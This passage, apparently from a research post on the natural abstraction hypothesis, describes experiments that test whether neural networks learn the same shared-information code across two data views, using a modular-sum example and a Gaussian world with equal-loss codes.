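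*Common Information Components Analysis* gives an example in which a linear method fails completely. Let *U* be a random whole number from 0 to 3. Each of two views consists of its own private random number from the same range and the sum of that number and *U*, where sums wrap around so that 3 + 1 gives 0. Subtracting the private number from the sum recovers *U* from either view. But any two of the four numbers are independent, so a method that uses only correlations finds nothing. A more flexible network could find *U*, but this world still couldn't separate the two theories. They agree whenever an exact natural latent exists, and here both predict a code with exactly the 2 bits of *U*. The Gaussian world separates them because its views have no exact label in common.

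Karakasis and Saad warn that networks capable of rich enough transformations can make two views agree on the training examples even if the views have nothing in common. A non-linear version of the experiment would therefore have to measure the code on new pairs and include a world with all three correlations set to zero.

All three theories may fail, and in the first test this would not be surprising. The two predicted codes have the same loss, but so does a continuous range of other codes. A code explains all the dependence in the first mode as long as its correlations with *X*'s number and *Y*'s number multiply to 0.9. A code with correlations of 0.949 for both carries 2.12 bits, while one with 0.99 and 0.909 carries 2.89 bits and has the same loss. Networks with even starting weights may end up near the balanced code only because nothing moves them away from it, so half of the networks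 start lopsided. If those networks stay lopsided, the starting weights rather than the world determine which summary a network uses. One defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis said that abstractions varying along a continuum would be evidence against it, and this result would be a small example of such variation.
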